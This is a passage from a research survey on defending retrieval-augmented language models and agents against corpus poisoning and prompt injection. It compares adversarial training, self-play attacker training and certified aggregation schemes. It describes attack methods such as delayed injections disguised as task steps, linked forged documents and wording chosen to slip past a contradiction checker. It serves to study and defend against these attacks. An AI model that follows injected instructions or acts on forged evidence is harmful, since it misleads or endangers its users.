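Hong and colleagues also trained the discriminator on one kind of false passage and tested it on the other. They concluded that a reader needs training on both kinds to handle both. This is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring how much protection remains when the type of false passage changes. The result favors the attacker, who can choose a type that the developers left out. However, the test measured accuracy with static passages, so its results can't be converted into an attack success rate.

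Zhu and colleagues tested ATM on fabrications by three language models, none of which was the attacker model used in training. Comparing ATM with RetRobust, as before, mixes up several differences between the two models. A cleaner comparison is between ATM after two rounds of adversarial training and the same model just before them, when it had learned to answer from documents but had seen no fabrications. The gain in exact match from those two rounds was:

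| Writer of the test fabrications | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8×7B | +8.0 | +2.0 | +2.4 |
| Mixtral-8×22B | +4.8 | +2.7 | +0.6 |
| Llama3-70B | +2.8 | +5.1 | +1.5 |

The gain is positive in all nine cells, so some of what the model learned carries over to new writers. The gain shrinks on Natural Questions as the writer becomes less like the Mistral model used in training, but it grows on TriviaQA, so there is no clear pattern of decline. Averaged over the three datasets, the gain is between 2.7 and 4.1 points for each writer, which is modest for a test in which half of the ten documents are fabricated.

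The same test includes a rare result for RAAT on false passages that its own developers didn't make. On passages fabricated by Mixtral-8×7B, RAAT scored 48.1 on Natural Questions, 60.6 on TriviaQA and 45.1 on WebQuestions. Before its adversarial rounds, ATM had never trained on a false passage, yet it scored 46.3, 57.8 and 44.9, less than 3 points behind RAAT on each dataset. When Fang and colleagues tested RAAT on their own entity swaps, it led a model trained only on correct passages by nearly 17 points. The smaller lead is what one would expect if much of RAAT's advantage depended on how its developers made the false passages, but it is only suggestive because the two comparisons use different baselines and different mixtures of documents.

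Neither experiment counted how often the model gave the fabricated answer, so the exact-match scores give only an upper bound on the attack success rate. The RbFT experiment is even weaker evidence about adaptive attackers, because Tu and colleagues made the training and test counterfactuals with the same model and prompts.

ATM faced a feedback-driven attacker only during its own training. When the generator read that attacker's fabrications, its loss on the correct answer rose over successive rounds. Zhu and colleagues reasonably interpret this as the attacker getting stronger, but it also means that the attacker was still finding passages that hurt the generator. They reported no accuracy or ASR against the final attacker, so it is unknown how many answers it could have changed.

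### A retriever trained to rank poison lower

Developers can also train the retriever, so that false passages never reach the generator. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, do this in the first of two layers of defense. (An unrelated detector by Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, is also called RAGuard. It involves no trained generator.)

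Kumar and colleagues had a language model rewrite correct passages in three ways: adding invented facts, flipping a key fact, or inserting a misleading step of reasoning. For each question $q$, with correct passage $d^+$ and a false or unrelated passage $d^-$, the retriever's training loss is

$$L = \max\big(0,\; s(q, d^-) - s(q, d^+) + 0.2\big),$$

where $s$ is the similarity between question and passage. The loss is zero once the correct passage scores at least 0.2 higher than the other one. Of the training examples, 30% used a false rewrite as $d^-$ and the rest used a random clean passage. The generator, GPT-4o-mini, had no special training.

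With 10% of the corpus examples poisoned, the attack success rate was 7.2% for the trained retriever and 10.1% for the untrained one. With 5% poisoned, the trained retriever did worse, at 9.1% against 6.1%. Kumar and colleagues ran each condition once, with between 33 and 190 attackable questions. With 33 questions, 6.1% and 9.1% would be two and three successful attacks, so the apparent harm may reflect a single question. The evidence for a benefit at 10% is hardly stronger.

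The attack was weak. Without any defense, it succeeded on at most about a tenth of the questions, while PoisonedRAG typically succeeds on most. This is partly because Kumar and colleagues count a success only when the false passage outranks the correct one and also misleads the generator. But the attacker was also static, and its passages came from the same three families as the training passages and kept most of the original keywords. A plain keyword search let almost none of them succeed, though it also found few correct passages. Kumar and colleagues say that they have not yet run PoisonedRAG, and they exclude gradient attacks from their claims. They also warn that the retriever may have partly memorized which passages go with the training questions. On a medical corpus, the attack success rate was about the same for the trained and untrained retrievers.

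Their second layer reduced the measured ASR to zero in every run they completed, but it filters passages and involves no training. It generates an answer from all five passages, regenerates it with each passage left out in turn, and removes the passage whose absence changes the answer most or leaves the model most certain. The researchers say this fails when two planted passages support the same false claim, because removing either one leaves the answer unchanged. PoisonedRAG plants several agreeing passages by default.

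### Invented notices in training, real scams in the test

The strongest evidence that this kind of training transfers comes from outside question answering. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants with simulated tools for submitting web forms, sending payments, messaging people and adding calendar entries. The assistant reads a notice and usually has to rate its credibility from 1 to 7. The user then asks it to do what the notice requires. If the notice is false, carrying out the request is harmful.

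Untrained models often acted on notices they had judged untrustworthy. Across five models, the share of false notices that a model acted on after rating them 3 or lower ranged from 27% to 99%. Similarly, models that learned to label passages in RbFT did not fully learn to disregard them.

The researchers then fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT, on 249 false notices with a refusal as the target and 249 genuine notices with the correct action as the target. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the false notices, 192 of which were on consumer finance and technology or on disaster and health scams. Because a change in behavior could have come just from practicing with the tools, the researchers also trained a control version of each model on genuine notices only, for the same amount of time. They trained each version three times.

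The test used 204 archived attacks that real people had circulated: 104 claims from fact-checking sites and 100 fraudulent text messages. It also used 203 genuine requests, one fewer because one attack had no valid genuine counterpart. The table gives the share of attacks on which the model took the harmful action and the share of genuine requests it carried out correctly.

| Model | Rates the notice first? | Harmful, untrained | Harmful, control | Harmful, trained on false notices | Genuine, untrained | Genuine, trained on false notices |
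|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Yes | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% | 97.5% | 96.6% |
| Llama | No | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% | 97.5% | 99.3% |
| Gemma | Yes | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 97.5% | 83.9% |
| Gemma | No | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% | 97.5% | 99.0% |

When the models rated the notice first, training on false notices cut harmful actions by 50 percentage points on Llama and 71 on Gemma compared with the untrained models. Kanaan and colleagues emphasize the reductions relative to the control, 70 and 83 points, which isolate the effect of the false notices. But the control had become more willing to act than the untrained models, so a developer deciding whether to use the training should look at the smaller reductions, which are still large.

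On genuine requests, the trained Llama scored about 1 point lower than its untrained version and 3 points lower than the control. The trained Gemma scored 14 and 15 points lower, which means it failed on about one request in six. Kanaan and colleagues call the training effective on Llama and "protective but costly" on Gemma.

Dropping the rating step removes Gemma's performance loss, but also much of the protection on both models. Llama's results without the step also varied widely across training runs, with an average reduction of 27 points against the control and a 95% interval from a 62-point reduction to an 8-point increase. Adding a warning to the trained models' prompt, with the rating step in place, reduced harmful actions further, to 12.9% and 7.4%. It also cut correct handling of genuine requests to 76.0% and 71.6%, and the researchers advise against the combination.

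The scammers wrote their messages for people, without knowing about these models, so they too are static attackers. The result is still notable because the test attacks came from a different source than the training notices, so the training can't have worked only by teaching the models to recognize GPT-4o's prose.

The training may have taught the models to rely on cues that an attacker could avoid. In the one training pair printed in full, the false notice says that a university is closing immediately and that recipients will lose their financial aid unless they submit a form by 5 p.m., while the genuine notice announces that registration is open for a volunteer fair. A model could tell these apart by urgency and threats alone. Real scams tend to contain both, but an informed attacker would write a calm notice. In a separate experiment on untrained models, adding obvious scam cues to a notice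 lowered its credibility rating by about a point but reduced harmful actions by only 5 percentage points. No matching experiment tested whether the trained models depend on such cues, and Kanaan and colleagues list adaptive attacks as future work.

The task is also easier than question answering in one respect, because an assistant that suspects a notice can decline to act, which counts as a complete success. A generator given a poisoned passage can also decline, but then the user gets no answer.

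### Does the robustness transfer, or has it met no serious attacker?

Training on false text may teach a model to resist false text from other sources, though the evidence supports this only within limits. The training may also have looked good because nobody has tried hard to beat it. The resistance seems to carry over to new writers of the same kind of text, since ATM gained a little with every fabricator and the models trained on invented notices resisted many real scams. It seems to carry over less well to new kinds of false passages, judging by the cross-test of Hong and colleagues and RAAT's shrinking lead.

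A model's weights may also provide substantial resistance without any published noise training. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* compared ten language models as generators on Natural Questions, and Anthropic's Claude resisted markedly better than the others, especially when the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer. The cause is unknown, and the attacks were not tailored to Claude, so this too is robustness to static attackers.

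Good results on static tests can't show which of the two readings is right, because defenses that later failed, such as MetaSecAlign, also did well on them. Static tests are still relevant to false text written with no particular model in mind. Much of the false text on the web is of this kind, and training a generator to be wary of it probably makes the generator safer.

The rating step in *Beyond Belief* suggests that the defense would hold up poorly against an attacker who targets the model. Omitting that one question before the user's request raised Llama's rate of harmful actions from 27.3% to 70.9%, and Gemma's from 15.5% to 43.8%, with the same weights and the same scams. Nobody had searched for this weakness. A poisoner can't edit the system's prompt but can rewrite the planted passage as often as needed, and a deliberate search would probably find other weak points in a defense that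 loses this much to an incidental change of format.

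## Does training against an attacker that keeps learning work better?

Developers can include an attacker in training instead of collecting the bad passages in advance. The attacker keeps looking for documents that mislead the current version of the model, and the model trains on whatever the attacker finds. When the attacker is also a model that learns during training, researchers call the method self-play.

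ATM used a simple form of training against an attacker that keeps learning in 2024. Several groups took the idea much further in 2026, but they trained assistants to resist injected instructions or harmful requests, not false evidence, so their results apply only indirectly to corpus poisoning.

### One round of self-play

Suppose an assistant has to summarize a user's new emails, and the attacker can write one of them. The attacker's goal is to make the assistant send a password to an outside address. A round of self-play then goes roughly like this:

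1. The training software picks a task for the defender, a place where the attacker may write, and a goal for the attacker.
2. The attacker model writes an email. In some versions it can first try drafts on the defender and read the responses.
3. The software inserts the email, and the defender carries out the user's task.
4. A program or a judge model checks whether the defender sent the password and whether it finished the summary.
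5. Both models receive a reward for this same episode, and reinforcement learning makes whatever earned a high reward more likely next time.
6. The next round starts with the updated models.

Some methods update both models together, as here, and others alternate between improving the attack and improving the defense.

The rewards have to discourage a defender from staying safe by refusing to work. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, give the defender 1 if it finishes the task safely, −0.2 if it stays safe without finishing, and −1 if the attack succeeds. The attacker gets 1 for a success and 0.05 for a failed attempt in the right format. If $S$ is the share of episodes that the defender finishes safely and $A$ is the attack success rate, the defender's average reward is

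$$1.2\,S - 0.8\,A - 0.2.$$

A defender that refuses everything scores −0.2. One that finishes every task but follows 30% of the injections scores 0.40, and one that finishes 60% of the tasks and follows no injections scores 0.52.

With a fixed pool of attacks, the defender's loss can fall almost to zero, and further training then teaches it little. RAAT's min-max objective has the same limit, because it chooses among contexts prepared in advance. In self-play the loss goes up again whenever the attacker finds something new that works. If $A_\phi$ is an attacker with weights $\phi$, and $L(\theta; d)$ is the defender's loss on a document $d$, the training is roughly a search for

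$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{d \sim A_\phi} \big[ L(\theta; d) \big].$$

The inner maximum covers only documents this attacker can learn to write, so it is still a lower bound on the loss under the worst possible document. A better attacker brings the bound closer to the worst case, but training does not directly show how close.

### GPT-Red and its many defenders

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published example, an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models. The attacker is allowed to change one tool response, such as a search result, or a few unimportant files. It usually sees the user's latest message, and it can test drafts on the defender a limited number of times, sometimes with access to output probabilities. An attack that breaks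 these rules receives no reward.

To test whether it matters that the attacker learns, Wallace and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker. The first was a frozen language model with a fixed prompt. The second was also frozen but could refine its drafts by querying the defender, and the third learned through self-play. On held-out tests, the defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. They report this result only as curves on a graph.

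Those tests probably favor self-play somewhat. OpenAI uses six benchmarks for this type of injection, in which the attack sits in a chat message. Four contain attacks from other attackers that OpenAI had trained, another mixes attacks from several automated sources, and only one contains attacks from people.

Self-play can also fail if the attacker finds one trick that works and repeats it. In early runs with a single defender, GPT-Red's predecessors often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against several defenders with different strengths reduced this problem, since one trick no longer worked on all of them. In a demonstration with nine frozen defenders, attacks that succeeded against one often failed against others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to probe for each model's weaknesses. When Wallace and colleagues trained attackers against a fixed defender, the attackers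 did well against that defender but worse against others, and were more likely to repeat themselves.

The commercial model GPT-5.6 was trained on a large pool of attacks from a strong attacker, GPT-Red, that was no longer learning. According to OpenAI's announcement, the company used GPT-Red to write the attacks after GPT-Red had finished training.

The reported gains are nonetheless large. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of the GPT-Red attacks that imitate the model's own private reasoning, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. When GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks in scenarios copied from a public competition, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 did less well on harder material that OpenAI had kept out of its training, including GPT-Red's strongest attacks and a whole domain of coding tasks. Its robustness there ranged from just over 50% to 89%, although Wallace and colleagues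 note that grading errors keep some scores below 100%.

### Freezing one side at a time

*CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence on what is gained by training against an attacker that keeps learning. It first shows that small changes to the attacks can get around training on fixed ones. Yang and colleagues rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand so that the malicious request looked like a normal step in the user's task and took effect only a few steps later. They kept the attacker's goal, the place of injection and the targeted tool the same. The attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 20.8% against MetaSecAlign, and from 8.3% to 54.2% and from 14.6% to 33.3% against two filters.

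The attacker in CoDeL adapts by search rather than by training. For each task, it searches a tree of choices about when to inject, which method to use, and what to write, with a language model supplying the text. The search returns most often to branches that have succeeded and whose attacks took longest to make the defender go wrong, but it still tries some new ones. After each round of search, Yang and colleagues fine-tune the defender on what the search has found, mixed with ordinary tasks.

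They then froze each side in turn and followed the ASR over the rounds:

| Which side changes | ASR at the start | ASR later |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 29.4% | 3.2% in the tenth round |
| Only the defender (fixed AgentDojo attacks) | 40.4% | 4.5% within three rounds, then slowly to 0% |
| Only the attacker | 27.3% | 66.2% |

The last row shows that the search finds better attacks when the defender does not adapt. Without the preference for delayed attacks, the search leveled off at about 51%. The first two rows are harder to compare because the defender faced a different attacker in each. Training on the fixed suite looks better only because the defender had learned all it could from the suite within three rounds.

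On AgentDojo, training against an attacker that keeps learning worked better than training on a fixed suite of attacks. The undefended Qwen2.5-7B had an attack success rate (ASR) of 36.4%, compared with 9.7% for the version trained on the fixed suite and 4.2% for the version trained against the search. Training on fixed attacks had therefore already removed most of the risk, and training against the search more than halved what remained. The fixed-suite version had reached 0% ASR in training, and it probably did much worse on AgentDojo because it had partly learned those particular attacks. The version trained against the search was also slightly better at ordinary tasks, completing 77.9% of them compared with 70.4%.

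### Keeping old opponents

A defender trained only against the latest attacker may forget how to resist earlier ones. In CoER, Zhang and colleagues train with up to four saved copies of each side. Of the attacked episodes, 40% pair the current attacker with the current defender, 25% pair the current defender with an old attacker, 25% pair the current attacker with an old defender, and the rest use fixed attack templates. Both sides start from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. The attacker can write at several points in one task and see how the defender reacted to its earlier attempts.

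Zhang and colleagues tested each version of the defender on 1,187 cases, always against the same frozen attacker from their self-play training:

| Training | ASR | Tasks finished safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Fixed attack templates | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Self-play, latest opponents only | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Self-play with old opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, then fine-tuning on demonstrations | 0.2% | 76.2% |

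Training against old opponents lowered the attack success rate by just over 2 points, and the comparison used one training run for each setup. Self-play overall did better than training on templates, but the defender still obeyed the attacker in about a quarter of cases.

The last step made the big difference. Zhang and colleagues turned the saved attackers on two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and kept the episodes in which those models finished the task safely. They fine-tuned the defender on 5,760 such demonstrations, about 15% of which involved no attack. To see whether self-play still mattered, they varied both the starting model and the attacks used to collect the demonstrations:

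| Starting model | ASR with demonstrations under fixed attacks | ASR with demonstrations under self-play attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| After self-play | 9.0% | 0.25% |

Self-play helped both as a source of attacks and as a starting point. But the untrained model with demonstrations collected under fixed attacks, at 15.0%, beat the self-play defender that had seen no demonstrations. A small model may gain more from copying how a stronger one handles attacks than from long training against an opponent of its own size.

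### Training partners and strangers

The 0.2% rate is against an attacker that CoER's own training produced, and related attackers had also shaped the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues ran another test on 949 cases from AgentLAB, another group's benchmark, with attacks written by GPT-5.4. These cases involved types of attack goal that the training had left out.

| Defender | ASR, self-play attacker | ASR, GPT-5.4 |
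|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.3% | 37.4% |
| After self-play | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| After demonstrations as well | 0.2% | 14.1% |

The demonstrations lowered the ASR by more than 25 points against the familiar attacker and by less than 2 points against GPT-5.4. The two columns also cover different tasks, so the attacker may not explain the whole gap. Even so, the 0.2% was a very poor predictor of what an unfamiliar attacker could do.

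In another test, they froze the finished defender and kept training only the attacker, whose success rate never rose above 0.59%. GPT-5.4 reached 14.1% with at most one chance to revise each attack. As with thermometer encoding, the attacker with less access did better, which suggests that the extra training missed weaknesses in the defender. Repeated attempts also raised the share of cases in which at least one attack succeeded, from 0.25% to almost 5% when four saved attackers each tried twice.

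Yang and colleagues tested CoDeL against two attack suites by other researchers, both of which adapt their injections to the defense. CoDeL's attack success rate (ASR) was 8.1% on the first and 12.4% on the second, compared with 4.2% on ordinary AgentDojo. MetaSecAlign's ASR rose from 6.8% to 18.9% and 17.5%. CoDeL had the lower ASR on both suites, but on the second its ASR nearly tripled, a slightly larger relative increase than MetaSecAlign's.

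Researchers have tested the same question with jailbreaks. In *Peer Pressure* (2026), the final attacker got past the filter it had trained with on 9.3% of attempts, past a filter trained against a frozen attacker on 18.6%, and past an outside filter called WildGuard on 27.8%. Training against an attacker that kept learning halved the rate, but this was measured only with that same attacker. The attacker's quality also seems to matter. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that a Qwen2.5-7B defender resisted outside jailbreak benchmarks better after training against a 14-billion-parameter attacker than after training against a 7-billion-parameter one.

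Co-training can also fail even when the defender's training accuracy is perfect. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes a run in which the defender reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs, yet the attacker's success rate ended between 57% and 65%. The rate against a frozen defender ended between 51% and 67%, so training the defender barely helped. The attacks also became less varied, with the share framed as hypothetical questions rising from 16% to 56%. In another run with half the training step size, the attacker's success rate ended between 25% and 35%. Each setting was run only once, so chance may explain part of these results.

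Independent tests are scarce. Zhang and colleagues tested three defenders that other groups had trained against evolving jailbreak attackers. MAGIC had an attack success rate of 18.6% and finished only 25.5% of tasks when nobody attacked it. Two versions of Lifelong Defender had attack success rates of 0.8% and 2.4%, but finished only 5.7% and 7.6% of tasks. Their developers had trained them for conversation, not tool use, which put them at a disadvantage in this test.

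There seems to be no outside test of GPT-5.6's resistance to prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that the published figures come from OpenAI's own evaluations. OpenAI reran attacks that people had written for the public competition, and GPT-5.6 resisted all but one, which OpenAI judged a grading error. But people wrote those attacks before GPT-5.6 existed, so the rerun tested it only against static attackers.

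### When the false documents evolve

All these defenders learned to resist commands or harmful requests. In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead use an attacker that keeps revising how it forges evidence. The target is a search agent, a language model that runs its own web searches over several steps before it answers. The attacker keeps up to ten strategies, written in plain language. For each question, it picks one, writes a forged document and adds it to the search results. After each round, a language model compares the attempts that worked with those that failed and rewrites the strategies. One early strategy was only to write contradictory historical accounts. A later version was to write several linked fake documents that all support the same wrong fact, so that the agent would see seemingly independent sources agreeing.

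Wang and colleagues defend the agent only by describing the attack strategies in its system prompt and updating that description as the strategies change. They never train the agent's weights, so the study measures how well a warning works against evolving false evidence and can't show what noise-robustness training would do.

They tested five models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5.1, on 100 questions from each of three datasets. They counted an attack as successful if the agent accepted the forged document as evidence, or if it noticed a conflict it couldn't resolve and gave no answer. The table shows averages over all fifteen combinations of model and dataset. Before the update, the agent's prompt has no description of the attack, except in round 3, when it has only the previous round's description.

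| Attack | Accepts forgery, before update | Gives up, before update | Accepts forgery, after update | Gives up, after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | 9% | 12% | 8% | 10% |
| AuthChain | 51% | 5% | 24% | 14% |
| Evolved, round 1 | 27% | 48% | 17% | 44% |
| Evolved, round 3 | 16% | 49% | 17% | 48% |

A description of AuthChain cut the share of accepted forgeries by half. Warnings weakened the evolved attacks much less, and in round 3 the update made no difference overall. But the evolved attacks mostly worked by making the agent give up. An attacker who wanted one particular wrong answer would have done better with AuthChain, at least against an agent without a warning. This may be because Wang and colleagues gave strategies the same credit for either outcome, so their scoring didn't favor the harder one. An agent that fails to answer about half the questions is still a serious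 problem for users.

Apparently nobody has trained a generator's weights against false documents that evolve in this way. ATM remains the closest attempt.

In self-play on false evidence, a generator under constant attack can also raise its reward by memorizing the answers to its training questions, or by trusting its parametric knowledge whenever passages disagree. Self-play on injected instructions mostly avoids this problem. Clean episodes wouldn't prevent it if the model's knowledge and the documents agree in them. The training would need many questions on which the documents are right and the model's own knowledge is wrong or out of date.

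## What do certified aggregation defenses guarantee, and how?

With noise-robustness training, the generator still reads clean and poisoned passages together, so one planted passage can influence how the model interprets all the others. Certified aggregation separates the passages so that each poisoned one can corrupt only a limited share of the evidence, then combines the results using a rule whose worst case researchers can calculate.

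### Answering from each passage separately

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced RobustRAG, which they describe as the first defense with a proven guarantee against this kind of attack. It splits the K retrieved passages, in ranked order, into $m = \lceil K/\omega \rceil$ groups of $\omega$ consecutive passages, with $\omega = 1$ by default. The generator answers the question separately for each group and is told to reply "I don't know" if the group has no relevant information. Each passage belongs to only one group, so B poisoned passages can corrupt at most B of the m answers.

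For multiple-choice questions, the defense can count votes. Each poisoned passage adds at most one vote to a wrong option. If the honest passages put the right option ahead by more than B votes, an attacker limited to B poisoned passages can't change the result.

Free text is harder to count, because "Sam Altman" and "The CEO is Altman" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, meaning the informative words and the phrases they form, and counts how many answers contain each keyword. It counts a keyword only once per answer, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a name a hundred times. It then drops every keyword whose count is below the threshold

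$$\mu = \min(\alpha n, \beta),$$

where $n$ is the number of answers other than "I don't know". For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 3$. Finally, the generator receives the question and the surviving keywords in alphabetical order, without any of the passages, and writes the reply.

### Ten passages, one of them poisoned

Suppose the question is who runs OpenAI, K is 10, and the attacker has planted one passage that names Tim Cook. It has pushed the lowest-ranked honest passage out of the top ten, leaving nine honest ones. Six of them yield "Sam Altman", two yield "I don't know", and one, a news item from the few days in 2023 when Mira Murati was interim chief executive, yields "Mira Murati". Counting the attacker's answer but not the two "I don't know" answers, $n$ is 8 and the threshold is $\min(1.6, 3) = 1.6$.

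| Answer | Count from honest passages | Highest count with the attacker's help | Outcome at a threshold of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | 6 | 7 | Always kept |
| Mira Murati | 1 | 2 | Kept only if the attacker's passage also names her |
| Tim Cook | 0 | 1 | Always dropped |

The attacker can't get "Tim Cook" into the final prompt, whatever the passage says. The attacker can only push some, all or none of the three keywords from Murati's name ("Mira", "Murati" and the full name) over the threshold, so there are eight possible keyword lists. A researcher can run the generator on all eight. If every reply contains "Sam Altman", no single planted passage can prevent the correct answer on this question.

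The example depends on having enough honest answers. If only three honest passages had yielded an answer, $n$ would be 4 and the threshold 0.8, so "Tim Cook" would survive with its count of 1. The threshold exceeds 1 only if at least five honest passages yield an answer. Xiang and colleagues' published certification procedure considers only keywords from honest passages and does not check for a threshold this low. Unless their code adds such a check, it would wrongly certify some questions with few honest answers, and the certified figures would be too high.

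If two poisoned passages agree, "Tim Cook" has a count of 2. The threshold can't exceed 2 when K is 10, so under the default settings this rule can't certify any question against two poisoned passages. Raising $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixes this but also removes more keywords from unpoisoned passages.

Keywords lose a lot of information when answers are long, so RobustRAG has a second rule, secure decoding, which combines the passages during generation. At each step, the generator predicts the next token separately from each passage, and RobustRAG adds up the probabilities. It picks the token with the highest total if it leads the runner-up by more than a margin $\eta$. Otherwise, it picks the token the model would have written without any passages.

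A probability can't exceed 1, so each poisoned passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the honest passages give "Sam" a total of 5.4 and "Mira" 0.9, one planted passage can reduce the lead from 4.5 to 3.5 but can't reverse it. With the margin $\eta = 0$, the setting for short answers, a step is safe if the honest lead is greater than B, and the certificate requires this at every step. For longer texts, Xiang and colleagues use a margin of 1 or 4. When $\eta$ is at least B, the attacker can make the model fall back on what it would have written without retrieval, but can't force a token of their choosing. A large margin therefore makes the text rely more on parametric knowledge.

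### Certified accuracy

Let $P_q$ be the K passages that the system retrieves for question $q$ without an attack, and let $\mathcal{A}(P_q, B)$ be every list an attacker could turn it into by inserting B passages with any content at any rank. If $f$ is the defended system and $M$ is 1 when the correct answer $y_q$ occurs in the response, then

$$\tau_q = \min_{P' \in \mathcal{A}(P_q, B)} M\big(y_q, f(q, P')\big)$$

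is 1 only if the system answers correctly under every possible attack of that size. Certified accuracy is the share of questions for which researchers can prove that $\tau_q = 1$. The set $\mathcal{A}$ is infinite, but the aggregation rule reduces it to a short list of possible responses, such as the eight in the example. When more than 15 keywords are within the attacker's control, Xiang and colleagues give up on the question and count it as zero.

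The attacker in this definition may know the defense, the model's weights, the corpus and the user's question, and may have unlimited computing power. This is more than any attacker on the ladder has. The proof doesn't depend on what the planted passages contain, so it covers injected instructions as well as false evidence.

The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who gets more than B passages into the top K, and it can't help if the honest passages are wrong. It assumes greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable token, because random choices would make the responses unpredictable. In its basic form, it also assumes the attacker only adds passages. An attacker who can rewrite any one of the ten original passages is stronger, since they can replace a good one instead of pushing out the lowest-ranked one. Against that attacker, certified accuracy with Mistral-7B fell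 from 71% to 59% on multiple-choice questions, and from 38% to 28% on short answers with the keyword rule.

Calculating $\tau_q$ requires the honest passages and the correct answer, so researchers can do it on a benchmark, but a deployed system can't do it for a user's question. Certified accuracy is a guarantee about a set of test questions, so a user can't tell from it whether a particular reply is protected.

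Xiang and colleagues used 100 questions from each of their question-answering datasets, with ten Google results per question, and allowed the attacker one poisoned passage. RealtimeQA consists of questions about the news, which models usually can't answer from memory. The figures below are for vote counting on the multiple-choice questions and the keyword rule on the others.

| Model and questions | No documents | Undefended, clean | RobustRAG, clean | RobustRAG, certified |
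|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, RealtimeQA multiple choice | 21% | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Llama 2 7B, RealtimeQA | 2% | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 10% | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, RealtimeQA multiple choice | 8% | 80.4% | 76.4% | 69.6% |
| GPT-3.5, RealtimeQA | 2% | 65.4% | 56.4% | 37.8% |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 24.6% | 58.8% | 54.2% | 37.0% |

Voting on a fixed set of options preserves most of the accuracy. With free-text answers, the certificate covers only about a third of the questions, even though nine of the ten passages are clean. One reason is that many search results don't contain the answer, so the clean passages often yield too few matching answers to outweigh a planted one.

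The first column is a useful baseline because corpus poisoning can't affect a model that ignores its documents, so that model's accuracy is certified. RobustRAG's certified accuracy is far above that baseline on RealtimeQA. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, it was 26% with keywords and 29% with secure decoding, below the 30% the model achieved without documents. RobustRAG still did better there when there was no attack, with 61% or 62% accuracy.

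### Looking for the largest group that agrees

RobustRAG's keyword rule discards the passages before the final answer is generated and does not use the retriever's ranking. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses separate answers only to decide which passages to trust, then gives those passages to the generator in full.

The generator first answers from each passage alone, and the software discards passages that yield "I don't know". A second model, trained to judge whether two statements contradict each other, then compares every pair of answers. The results form a contradiction graph, in which each passage is a point and a line connects any two whose answers conflict. The software looks for the largest set of points with no lines between them, called the maximum independent set. In the ten-passage OpenAI example, that set is the six passages that support Altman, and the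 generator then answers from those six.

When two sets are equally large, such as three honest passages supporting Altman and three planted ones supporting Cook, the software picks the set containing the highest-ranked passage. Shen and colleagues argue that reaching the top result is much harder than reaching the tenth. They have in mind web search, where engines have spent decades fighting manipulation of their rankings. Their argument is less plausible for a plain vector retriever, where PoisonedRAG's texts took nearly all of the top places.

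If the contradiction checker never makes a mistake and the number of poisoned passages, $B$, is less than half of the total, $K$, the method keeps exactly the honest passages. The $K - B$ honest passages all agree, so they form an independent set, meaning that no two of them contradict each other. An independent set that includes a poisoned passage can't include an honest one, because the two would conflict, so it has at most $B$ members. Since $B < K/2$, the honest set is larger.

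Real checkers make mistakes, so Shen and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for cases where at most one passage in five is poisoned. If the checker's error rates are low enough and its errors are independent, the chance of a poisoned passage entering the chosen set shrinks exponentially as K grows. With ten passages, two of them poisoned, one choice of the theorem's constants requires the checker to see a false contradiction between honest answers less than 3.1% of the time and to miss a real contradiction less than about 23% of the time. The first limit gets stricter as the number of honest passages grows. The checker they used is wrong on about 9% of a standard benchmark and 30% of a deliberately difficult one. Those are overall error rates on other kinds of text, so they don't show whether the conditions hold here, but they aren't reassuring.

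In simulations with a 5% rate of false contradictions and a 20% or 40% rate of missed ones, poisoned passages almost never entered the chosen set until about three of ten passages, or seven of twenty, were poisoned. The simulated errors were random, though, and an attacker can look for wording that the checker gets wrong. Shen and colleagues tried this with the planted answer "A or B", where A is the correct answer and B the attacker's. The checker rarely treats this as contradicting "A". With the planted passage at the top of fifty results, this wording raised the share of questions on which the passage entered the chosen set from 61.4% to 72.4%. Overall accuracy didn't fall, because "A or B" also steers the answer less strongly towards B.

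### A guarantee with a probability

The time needed to find the largest independent set grows exponentially with K, so the search is quick for twenty passages but not for hundreds. For long lists, ReliabilityRAG instead draws T random samples of s passages each, favoring passages with higher weights. The weights add up to 1, and in the experiments each passage weighs 0.9 times as much as the one ranked above it. The generator answers from each sample, and the contradiction graph then connects samples instead of passages.

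Let $\eta_w$ be the total weight of the poisoned passages. A sample is clean with probability

$$p = (1 - \eta_w)^s.$$

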